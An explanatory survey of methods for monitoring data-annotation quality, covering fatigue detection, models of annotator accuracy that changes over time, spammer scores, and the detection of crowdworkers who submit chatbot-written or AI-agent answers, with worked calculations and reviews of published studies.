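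**Recurring calibration items.** Abdulmumin and colleagues propose that annotators relabel a small fixed set from the training batch at the start of each new batch. But annotators may remember answers they discussed in training, and they are freshest at the start of a batch. It is better to draw comparable gold items from a larger pool and scatter them through the session. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 200 gold items from each of the two periods. That is too many for one session, but eight items in the first hour and eight in the last give 200 for each period over 25 sessions. Pooling sessions can reveal a regular decline within them, but it is too slow to show that someone is tired today. To detect a change over weeks, the team can combine results across annotators, which reaches the required number sooner.

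Calculating kappa for each batch takes no extra labels if several people already label each item. In batches of 500, a drop like the one after the Setswana project's fourth batch is far too large to be chance, and the team could have stopped there to find out why. Kappa also falls when a batch contains harder items, so interpreting a drop requires the gold scores.

**Runs of one label.** Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when an annotator's average run exceeds 1.8 labels. Careful annotators produce runs too, and their length depends on the mix of labels. If the items come in random order and label k makes up a share pₖ of an annotator's answers, the expected average run is

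1 / (1 − Σ pₖ²)

The final Setswana labels were about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, for which the formula gives an average run of 1.62. For a batch that is 60% neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive, it gives 1.80, which would bring even a fully attentive annotator close to triggering an alert. The team should therefore compare each person's average run with the formula's value for their own mix of labels. Someone who increasingly picks "neutral" to save effort raises both figures, so the team should check separately for changes in the mix.

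Getting faster is a poor warning sign of fatigue, because people get quicker at any task they repeat. Mechanical Turk workers who checked questions and answers sped up by about 25% with no loss of accuracy, and the mammogram readers sped up by a similar amount while raising fewer false alarms.

An alert is a reason to check the labels made after the change. The quickest way is to have a rested annotator relabel a sample of items from before and after it, without knowing which are which. If the later labels are worse, the team can relabel those items or use a statistical model that allows accuracy to change over time. Some systems also account for tiredness when assigning items to annotators.

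## Modelling accuracy that rises and falls over time

A team that knows when each label came in can give more weight to labels an annotator made while fresh than to those made while tired. Most aggregation methods, including Dawid and Skene's model, can't do this because they treat each annotator's accuracy as constant.

An annotator might label 95% of items correctly in the first half of a day and 75% in the second. In a two-class task, this person's log-odds vote weight, ln(p / (1 − p)), should be 2.94 early and 1.10 late. A method that uses only the 85% average assigns a weight of 1.73 all day. If two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time label the same items, their combined weight is 1.69. With a fixed weight of 1.73, the first annotator always outvotes them, so only 75% of the late items are labelled correctly. With the correct late weight, the colleagues overrule the first annotator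 when they agree, which raises accuracy on the late items to 80.5%. Accuracy on the early items doesn't change, because the first annotator's correct early weight also outvotes the pair.

That gain of over five points assumes the team knows both accuracies exactly. In practice, the team has to estimate these changing accuracies from a limited number of gold items.

### Forgetting old answers

The simplest method is to score each annotator on a moving window of recent gold items, such as the last 20. If accuracy drops suddenly from 95% to 75%, the estimate will be about 85% after ten more gold items, because half of the items in the window are from before the drop.

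A discounted count fades old answers out gradually. The team keeps two totals for each annotator, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. After each gold item it multiplies both totals by a discount d, slightly below 1, and adds 1 to whichever total the new answer belongs to. The estimated accuracy is

right / (right + wrong)

With d = 0.9, the newest answer counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9 and the one before that as 0.81. The sum of the two totals levels off at 1/(1 − d), or 10. Here are five updates for an annotator who has been 95% accurate so far. The last column shows an ordinary running accuracy for someone who started with 95 right answers out of 100.

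| New answer | Right | Wrong | Discounted estimate | Running accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 9.50 | 0.50 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong | 8.55 | 1.45 | 85.5% | 94.1% |
| Right | 8.70 | 1.30 | 87.0% | 94.1% |
| Wrong | 7.83 | 2.17 | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Right | 8.04 | 1.96 | 80.4% | 93.3% |
| Right | 8.24 | 1.76 | 82.4% | 93.3% |

In the first update, for example, the right total becomes 0.9 × 9.50 = 8.55 and the wrong total becomes 0.9 × 0.50 + 1 = 1.45.

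After one wrong answer, the running accuracy hardly moves, while the discounted estimate drops by almost ten points. That drop may be too large. An annotator who is still 95% accurate gets about one gold item in 20 wrong, so the estimate will regularly drop like this even when their accuracy hasn't changed.

A lower discount d makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier. If the true accuracy p is steady, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 + d)). If accuracy changes suddenly, a fraction dⁿ of the change is, on average, still missing from the estimate after n gold items.

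| Discount | Noise when accuracy is steady at 85% | Gold items before the estimate covers half of a sudden fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | ±12 points | about 3 |
| 0.90 | ±8 points | about 7 |
| 0.95 | ±6 points | about 14 |
| 0.98 | ±4 points | about 34 |

If one item in ten is gold, an accuracy estimate with a discount of 0.98 takes about 340 labels to reflect half of the fall, and by then the shift may be over. A discount of 0.9 takes only about 70. But at 0.9, an error of eight points either way moves the vote weight of a steady 85% annotator between 1.21 and 2.59. That range is most of the gap between the tired and fresh weights in the first example. With few gold items, tracking one annotator this closely can do as much harm as good.

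A team can choose the discount by checking which value would have best predicted each next gold answer in its past data. If the decline follows a regular daily pattern, the team can instead pool many sessions and estimate one accuracy for each hour of the shift.

The same method works for a full confusion matrix if the team keeps separate discounted totals for each true class. It can then track an annotator who becomes more reluctant to flag items as they tire.

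### A hidden accuracy that changes at each step

State-space models treat an annotator's accuracy as a hidden quantity that shifts a little between one answer and the next and has to be inferred from the answers. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) does this with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the current accuracy and reweights them after each answer.

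Suppose a filter has three equally likely guesses of an annotator's accuracy, 60%, 80% and 95%, which average 78%. The annotator then gets a gold item wrong. The probability of a wrong answer was 40% under the first guess, 20% under the second and 5% under the third, so their weights become 61.5%, 30.8% and 7.7%, and the weighted average falls to 69%. Before the next answer, the program moves each guess up or down by a small random amount, because the annotator's accuracy may have changed. These moves gradually reduce the influence of old evidence, so larger moves have much the same effect as a lower discount.

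Donmez and colleagues used the estimates to decide whom to ask next. They report that the filter tracked annotators' true accuracy well without gold items, and that it beat asking everyone and taking a majority vote. However, Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that this evidence came entirely from simulation. Without gold items, a program can only compare answers with labels it has inferred itself, so it may miss a decline that affects all annotators at once.

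In the simulated model, accuracy wanders with no level to return to. Jung and colleagues replaced this with

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + random noise

where the probability that answer t is correct is 1 / (1 + exp(−xₜ)). This makes x the logarithm of the odds of being right, the same quantity as the vote weight. Take an annotator who starts the day at x = 2.94, or 95% accuracy, with c = 0.11 and φ = 0.9. Ignoring the noise, x falls to 2.76 after one answer, 1.74 after ten (85% accuracy) and 1.32 after twenty (79%). It levels off at c/(1 − φ) = 1.10, which is 75%. The earlier model is the special case in which c = 0 and φ = 1.

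Jung and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary workers who each get five answers out of ten right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob gets the first four wrong and the last four right. Their running accuracy is the same, but Bob is the better choice for new items. The model represents Bob with a positive φ and Alice with a negative one. When φ lies between −1 and 1, modelled accuracy settles around a fixed level, so a team would have to restart the model each morning for someone who tires every afternoon and recovers overnight.

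The researchers tested the model on 63 crowdworkers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. It learned from each worker's first ten answers, then predicted whether each later one would be correct. For most workers, it predicted this better than running accuracy did. In a two-class task, predicting that a label is wrong amounts to predicting the other label, so the researchers could also use the model to correct the data. They discarded predictions with a probability between 30% and 70%. The remaining labels matched the experts' labels 79% of the time, compared with 71% when they used running accuracy and 59% for the workers' original labels.

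Some of the gain over the original labels may come from discarding the uncertain cases. The comparison with running accuracy is fairer, but running accuracy weights old and new answers equally, and a count that discounted older answers would have been a stronger baseline. Ten answers are also very few for estimating c, φ and the size of the noise. It isn't clear from this test that the more complex model is better than running accuracy.

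Other methods allow for changing accuracy when they aggregate labels. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) extends a Bayesian variant of Dawid and Skene's model to people whose performance changes, and applies it to volunteers who classified possible supernovae. Yang and colleagues designed a method that updates each worker's estimated quality in a single pass through the labels, so it needs about as much computing as majority voting. They prove that the estimate converges, which is useful when accuracy is steady but doesn't show how quickly the estimate would respond to a fall in accuracy.

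### Estimating how many items suit each person

The models so far allow accuracy to rise or fall at any time. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that an ordinary worker's attention rises during a warm-up period, peaks and then declines, and that the quality of each answer is proportional to attention at that point. The model measures time by the number of items completed. It also uses the content of the items, assuming that similar items tend to have the same label.

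Tu and colleagues model a worker's attention curve as a Poisson distribution with mean N/λ, where N is the number of items the worker receives. They estimate λ for each worker and interpret it as the number of items that suits that person, after which attention declines. Better workers had higher values of λ, so the paper recommends giving them more items.

The printed formula doesn't support that interpretation. A Poisson curve peaks near its mean, so attention should start to fall after about N/λ items, not λ. For a worker with 200 items and a λ of 50, that is about the fourth item. The curve is also very narrow. If attention peaks at the 50th item, it falls to about 2% of that peak by the 70th, whereas the studies of real work in the previous section mostly found declines of a few points.

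Tu and colleagues tested the model on answers about dogs, birds, quiz questions and news articles, with the effect of changing attention simulated. The full model was 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the same model without attention. The simulated attention followed the curves that the model assumed, so the test shows what a team could gain if those curves were right, but it isn't evidence that real attention follows them. The long-serving crowdworkers that Hata and colleagues studied showed little change of any kind.

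A more direct way to find a suitable workload is to check when in a session the pooled gold scores fall below the project's acceptable minimum.

### Six months on a commercial platform

*A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms Suitable for Online Deployment* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides much better data on real variation. It contains about six million timestamped labels from 2,413 workers on the crowdsourcing platform of the Chinese company NetEase. The labels cover roughly a million three-choice questions, such as which of three gestures differs most from the others. The platform issues questions in sets, each of one type and usually completed within a short period such as a day.

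In some sets, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also plotted two workers with more than 50,000 labels each. Both workers' accuracy in one set was moderately correlated (above 0.3) with their accuracy in the next few sets. Without such a correlation, a model couldn't use recent answers to predict the next ones.

These figures don't show how much of the variation came from the workers' condition. A worker who answers only a few questions in a set can score very badly by chance, and some sets were probably harder than others. Neighbouring sets may also have contained the same type of question, which would produce a correlation even if the workers' skill at each type never changed.

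A comparison of aggregation methods helps to separate the effects of question type from those of time. Wang and colleagues ran each method on all the labels together, then separately by question type, and then separately by set. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for three of the methods. ZenCrowd estimates a single reliability for each worker, and GLAD also estimates the difficulty of each item.

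| Method | All labels together | Separately by type | Separately by set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| GLAD | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| ZenCrowd | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.7 |

Splitting the labels by type made little difference to ZenCrowd, but splitting them by set raised its accuracy by 1.3 points more. Seven of the ten methods that estimate something about the workers did better by set than by type. Since every set within a type needs the same skill, this gain suggests that a worker's accuracy changes from one set to the next, though differences in difficulty between sets could explain part of the gain. The gains are modest, but they come from ordinary methods that don't model time, and any team with enough labels per batch can try the same split.

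### Speed and workload as warning signals

Platforms also record how people work, at no extra cost. Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, built a system called MSWEEM that feeds such records into a classifier. It uses throughput, the total number of tasks an annotator completed, as a signal of fatigue, and the seconds spent on each task as a signal of speed. It also uses the percentage of annotators who agreed on a label and the length of the text.

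The main test used 11,366 sentences from players of the strategy game Diplomacy to predict whether a message's recipient thought it was a lie. Separate classifiers first predicted four simpler labels, such as whether the message discussed a move or tried to build rapport. MSWEEM multiplied their outputs by one of the signals, and a small neural network then made the final prediction. On held-out data, the systems with signals beat the same ensembles without them by 14% on average. On a second dataset, about the popularity of Reddit comments, the gain was 12%.

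The comparison isolates the effect of adding some signal, using the best version of each, but not the effect of fatigue. On the Diplomacy data, the agreement percentage produced the largest gain, raising one network's F1 score from 0.380 to 0.553. With the best version of throughput, the same network reached only 0.445.

Even that comparison makes the fatigue signal look more useful than it was. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and 95.1% of the messages were in the "not deceptive" class. A program that always answers "not deceptive" scores 0.975 on that class and zero on the other, for an average of 0.487. No version of MSWEEM that used throughput alone beat this in the main results. Several of the improvements therefore only raised a poor system to the level of a program that always gives the same answer.

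Throughput is a doubtful measure of fatigue because it depends on experience as well as tiredness. In a separate task run by Ng and colleagues, workers with Mechanical Turk's Master's qualification completed an average of 620 tasks each, compared with about ten for other workers, and were much faster. Agreement tended to be lower on Diplomacy sentences whose annotators had high throughput (a correlation of −0.44), but that compares different people and sentences. The number of items an annotator has completed since their last break would be a better signal, and a team could test it by checking whether it predicts that person's errors on gold items.

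### Forgetting what a rare class looks like

An annotator can also become less accurate on one class without being tired. In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) distinguish mistakes, which people make because they haven't learned a category, from slips, which they make even though they know it. The researchers suggest that slips become more likely when a category hasn't appeared for a while, because it no longer comes easily to mind.

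Their model gives the probability of an error after a gap of t items since the annotator last saw that class:

γ / (1 + exp(−αt + λ))

The values of α, λ and γ can vary from person to person. With the values that Pandey and colleagues estimated from crowdworkers, the error rate is about 22% with no gap, 32% after 14 items and 59% after 50.

The researchers first had three graduate students sort 800 tweets about Hurricane Harvey into categories such as damage, rescue efforts and affected people. The students were less often right about a category after a long gap since it last appeared, though there were few long gaps. In a better controlled experiment, crowd workers labelled 20 tweets, with tweets about affected people in positions 4, 6 and 20. The researchers rotated three tweets through those positions so that one hard tweet could not explain the result. The error rates at the three positions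 were 32%, 18% and 48%. The last was significantly higher than the first two (p = 0.03), but the analysis had only 44 responses.

The last position also came at the end of the job, when people may rush to finish. In a second sequence, with such tweets evenly spaced at positions 9, 13 and 17, errors showed no clear trend (13%, 25% and 18%). That fits the forgetting explanation, but the second sequence ended with three other tweets, so it doesn't rule out rushing on the final tweet. An experiment with a long gap in the middle of the job would distinguish forgetting from rushing.

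Pandey and colleagues also designed an algorithm that temporarily holds back categories that appear too often or cause errors in other categories. It improved the classifier in simulations where the annotator forgot according to their formula, and did about as well as the other methods when the annotator never forgot. A simpler precaution is to spread examples of the rare class throughout the work. Gold items can serve as these examples.

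### Telling fatigue from harder items

A model that lets accuracy change will lower an annotator's estimated accuracy after any run of apparent errors, whatever caused them. If a team labels its easy items first, every annotator will seem to tire as the items get harder. A new instruction can have the same effect while annotators get used to it. Pay also matters, and Yin and Chen argue in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* that models of work quality should include changes in pay as well as learning and boredom.

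Gold items of similar difficulty, spread through the whole period, help to separate these causes because each tends to leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Gold scores fall with time since the last rest and recover after the next one |
| Harder ordinary items | Agreement falls on ordinary items, but gold scores stay level |
| New instructions | Gold scores change for many annotators from the same date, and a night's sleep makes no difference |
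| Forgetting a rare class | Gold scores fall on that class after a long gap and recover once it reappears |

After the instructions change, the team has to check the answer key before interpreting the scores. If the new rules change the correct answer to some gold items but the key still has the old answers, the most attentive annotators will be the first to fail those items.

Giving each annotator a different item order also helps a model separate fatigue from item difficulty. When everyone works in the same order, low accuracy on the last 100 items could be due to hard items or tired annotators. With different orders, one person labels an item while fresh and another labels the same item late in the day.

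Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, compared using all of the gold items at the start with keeping some back for periodic checks. They tested this on 49 workers who had judged web pages, with an average of 134 labels each. Predictions of later answers tended to be more accurate with periodic checks when fewer than 25 gold items were available.

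Between checks, Jung and Lease also updated the model with labels they couldn't verify. They entered each one as partly right and partly wrong, according to the worker's estimated accuracy. In one version, they reduced the weight of these guesses to a half, a third and so on until the next gold item. Learning from unverified labels improved the predictions more than adding one gold item did. But the guesses rely on accuracy measured earlier, so a team still needs the next gold item to check whether it has changed.

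## Detecting careless work, bots and answers written by AI

Tired or forgetful annotators are still trying to label correctly, but others only want the payment and submit whatever will be accepted with the least effort. Unlike saboteurs, who may work hard to get a particular wrong answer into the data, these annotators have no reason to cheat once cheating takes more effort than labelling.

### Ways to get paid without doing the work

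The simplest way to avoid doing the work is to click at random or give the same answer every time, and a script can do either.

One person may also run several accounts, which undermines majority voting. If someone runs two of the three accounts that label an item and gives the same answer from both, that answer always wins, so the majority vote is no more accurate than that person alone.

Several people can also share one account, or the person labelling may not be the person the company vetted. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts at labelling companies, most often Outlier, which is part of Scale AI. Workers in Kenya offered to label through accounts registered in richer countries, where the pay is higher, and to split the earnings with the account holder. Some sellers are scammers. One took $100 from the reporters,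 demanded more and never handed over an account.

People who rent accounts may be good at the work, and several the reporters met advertised skills in mathematics or science. But a qualification test that the account holder passed doesn't measure the renter's skill, and the account's accuracy record may combine several people's work.

Some annotators have a language model answer for them. The answers are often good, so the harm depends on what the team needs. A team collecting human opinions gets a model's opinions instead. A team that needs correct labels may well get them, but if three annotators consult the same model, the team is paying three times for one judgement.

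### The spammer score

A spammer's labels don't depend on the true class. To measure how close an annotator comes to this in a two-class task, Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, use sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (the share of negatives correctly passed). Someone who flags a random 30% of messages has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For any spammer the two add up to 1, which leads to the score

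(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

A spammer scores 0 and a perfect annotator scores 1. Here are the scores of five annotators checking messages for abuse, with their accuracy if one message in ten is abusive.

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Spammer score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Always answers "acceptable" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 90% |
| Weak but honest | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 65% |
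| Doesn't know the slang | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 97% |
| Consistently wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 10% |

The person who always answers "acceptable" ranks far above the weak but honest annotator on accuracy, although only the honest annotator's labels contain any information. The consistently wrong annotator gets a high score because a team can reverse their labels. To find these annotators, the team has to check the sign of the sum before squaring it.

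With more than two classes, the score compares every pair of rows in the confusion matrix:

1/(C(C − 1)) × Σ (difference between two rows' entries)²

Here C is the number of classes, and the sum covers every pair of rows and every label. Suppose an annotator always recognises scams but labels everything else "threat" or "acceptable" with equal probability. The squared differences between the scam row and each of the other two rows add up to 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5, and those two rows are identical, so the score is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0)/6 = 0.5.

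A low score doesn't prove dishonesty. Raykar and Yu count people who misunderstood the task as spammers too, since their labels are equally uninformative. Chance also affects the score, because squaring turns every random departure from zero into a positive number. A coin-tosser tested on 20 gold items of each class scores 0.025 on average. An honest annotator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 has a true score of only 0.04, so 20 items per class are too few to distinguish the two reliably.

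Raykar and Yu also built the score into an algorithm that needs no gold items. It estimates confusion matrices much as Dawid and Skene did, but assumes at first that each annotator is probably a spammer. It drops annotators whose labels don't provide enough evidence against that assumption, then estimates the true labels again from the rest. In their experiments, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer annotators. But because its initial labels come from the majority vote, it can mistake honest annotators for spammers when most votes come from people who always press "acceptable".

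### Early estimates of language-model use

The spammer score can't detect a worker who pastes in a good answer from a chatbot. To estimate how many workers did this, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023.

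General-purpose AI detectors did poorly on these summaries. One recognised only six of ten that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on summaries people had written for an older study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on held-out summaries, and 97% of the time when the abstracts being summarised were also new to it.

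The published estimate of 33% to 46% comes from two cut-offs. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) had at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) had at least a 98% probability. Because the sample is so small, the 95% intervals for these two figures together span 20% to 61%, which is wider than the published range.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter cut-off, but five summaries are too few to rule out a substantial rate of false alarms. The classifier attributed to AI ten of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, which suggests that workers had pasted a chatbot's output.

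The study's main limit is that Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so the figure doesn't apply to annotators who only have to click "abusive" or "acceptable".

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and again estimated that about a third of workers used AI. They then tested preventive measures on another 720 workers. They asked some indirectly, by telling them to write in their own words, or directly, by telling them not to use AI. Some saw the abstract as an image or couldn't paste text. The table shows estimated AI use.

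| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no significant effect by this measure.

Preventing AI use had drawbacks. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, asking workers directly not to use AI reduced the share of the abstract's key terms that they kept by 6.2%. Disabling paste also removes one of the best signs of AI use. Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers identified by strong evidence, such as text from ChatGPT's interface, admitted it.

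### How common AI answers are now

The best recent evidence on AI-assisted answers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, they obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific. They matched the chats by time to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, then used a language model to classify whether each overlapping chat had contributed to an answer.

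Workers had used AI to help with 1.0% of submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 people, or 5% of them, produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

That 1% is compatible with the earlier figure of a third, because most studies on Prolific don't ask for summaries of medical papers. A team that asks for written explanations should expect more AI use than one that asks for clicks. But AI use isn't limited to explanations, since more than half of the assisted submissions included AI help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

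The figure could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services at least monthly and the researchers didn't have their histories from those services. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly.

Suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't independently check who had used AI, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an artefact. Amazon has since closed Mechanical Turk, and a buyer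 can't assume that its former workers changed their habits when they moved to other platforms.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) reports that AI agents, programs that can complete a whole task unaided, can pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Whether many people use them this way is disputed. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk as agents, but 1% or less on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts, because they were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers had take the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

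Prolific funded that study, supplied the detector and employs two of the authors, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not released the detector to them. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. That is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the few agents detected on the other platforms may have been false alarms.

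*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports far higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. However, people probably pay more attention with a researcher in the room than at home. Some of the participants who failed online may therefore have been inattentive people, so the gap doesn't show what share were AI agents.

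### Fraud at companies that sell labels and survey answers

A labelling company can pass on bad work as well as filter it out. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ subject experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with gibberish, false information and AI-written reasoning, and in many cases still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story, telling Inc. in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents cover what contractors submitted, so they don't show how much of it Google received.

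Better-paid annotators also use AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost the work for using AI. One of them said reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, says it bans AI use and removes anyone it confirms has used it. Neither the contractors nor the company said how common AI use was.

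The best-documented fraud involved the sale of survey answers. In 2026, a Texas man admitted to taking part in a $10 million scheme to sell fabricated survey data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. An indictment the department announced in 2025 alleges that senior leaders of the research company Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had just used the company for a survey on meditation and was finishing several papers when he learned of the charges, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026).

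A buyer who leaves all the checking to the seller has no protection if the seller cheats. Buyers are safer if they write some gold items themselves and keep the answers secret.

### What the checks catch and what confuses them

Gold items are the best check for random and constant answers. They're less useful against AI, because a language model may answer them correctly. They also penalise honest annotators when the answer key is wrong. Easy questions can still catch people who use AI only for the writing. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Leading chatbots all answered that question correctly, so the researchers think some people had a model write their text but clicked through the rest without reading.

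Timing checks catch anyone who answers faster than a person could read the item. A stricter limit will also flag practised annotators, who speed up without losing accuracy. Timing checks may miss AI users altogether. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't significant. A team that wants fast, honest work should also check whether its own deadlines are too short. In a survey of 160 US data workers, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found that more than half of those with a target time per task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union recruited from a workforce it campaigns for, so the exact share may not be representative.

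Identical sentences from two accounts are strong evidence of copying, but identical class labels are not, because competent annotators agree on most items. Shared mistakes are more informative. If two people are each wrong on 10 of 100 items and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about one item. Eight shared mistakes are unlikely to be chance, but the cause could be copying, use of the same chatbot or a gap in knowledge that both people have.

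Network addresses can link accounts. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in Xu and Malkin's survey had closely related addresses, while none of those on Prolific did. But families, universities and labelling offices also share connections. Identity documents show only who opened an account, so accounts can be rented to other people. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also monitors behaviour after sign-up, and one man who managed a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

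Typing records are useful for written answers, although a single paste means little. About 31% of responses in Xu and Malkin's survey involved some copying or pasting, and some people draft in another program. The number of times someone leaves the page is even less informative. A rule based on it classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but only 46 of the 199 were suspected AI users, so a rule that flagged nobody would have classified 76.9% correctly. Neither record reveals much about annotators who only click on labels. Keystroke logging also intrudes on privacy, so a team should tell people about it and limit it to the task page.

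Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, which blocked one kind of cheating but apparently encouraged another. In their study, 29% of participants gave useless replies such as "yes" to open questions, and typing data was missing for 14%.

AI-text detectors are a poor basis for accusations. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that existing detectors are designed for long passages, not short, fragmentary answers. Cox obtained the OpenAI projects' instructions for reviewers, which forbid such tools as unreliable and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern. Human judges also make errors. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's survey agreed fairly well about which participants had used AI, but they passed 11 people whom the pasting and self-report rules had flagged and suspected six whom those rules had cleared.

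Different checks can reject very different shares of the same sample. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* applied three checks to 11,114 people. Trap questions rejected 18%, a commercial screening system 48% and a search for each person in voter records 64%. Many real adults aren't in voter records, so the last figure doesn't estimate fraud. A Pew chart shows that removing people who failed the trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of answering "yes" to everything, but removing those not found in voter records made it worse.

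### How many of the accused are honest

Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheats but also flags 5% of honest annotators. It flags 45 cheats and about 48 of the 950 honest annotators, so although the test sounds accurate, more than half of the people it flags are honest.

The share of flagged people who really cheated is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of annotators who cheat, s the share of cheats that the test catches, and f the share of honest people it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p, which the team seldom knows.

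| Cheats among 1,000 annotators | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of those flagged who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Repeating the test and acting on any single flag makes a team more likely to act against honest annotators. If a team tests everyone monthly with a 5% false alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, an honest annotator has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

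Flagging only people who fail two different tests is much fairer to honest people. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, about 41 cheats and two honest people fail both. But many tests' errors are not independent. For example, an honest person who drafts answers in another program will trigger both a paste alert and a page-switching alert, so the two alerts together are little more evidence of cheating than one.

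Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, because a few people account for most AI use. If a worker uses AI on 30% of tasks, the same test would flag about 31% of that worker's tasks, compared with 5% of an honest worker's. Investigating anyone with eight or more flags in 40 tasks would catch the heavy user 95% of the time and wrongly select, on average, fewer than one of the 950 honest annotators. This again assumes that false alarms are independent. A worker whose translation software triggers the test every time would get 40 flags out of 40, and the only way to find out why would be to talk to them.

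### What to do after a flag

A team can protect its data without dismissing flagged annotators by giving their labels less weight. In the example with 50 cheats, a flagged annotator has about a 51% chance of being honest. If honest annotators are right 90% of the time on a two-class task and cheats guess, a label from a flagged annotator is right about 70% of the time. That label should have a log-odds weight of about 0.87, compared with 2.20 for a label from an annotator known to be honest. The team can use the lower weight while it gives the annotator more gold items, then raise it or reduce it to zero depending on the results.

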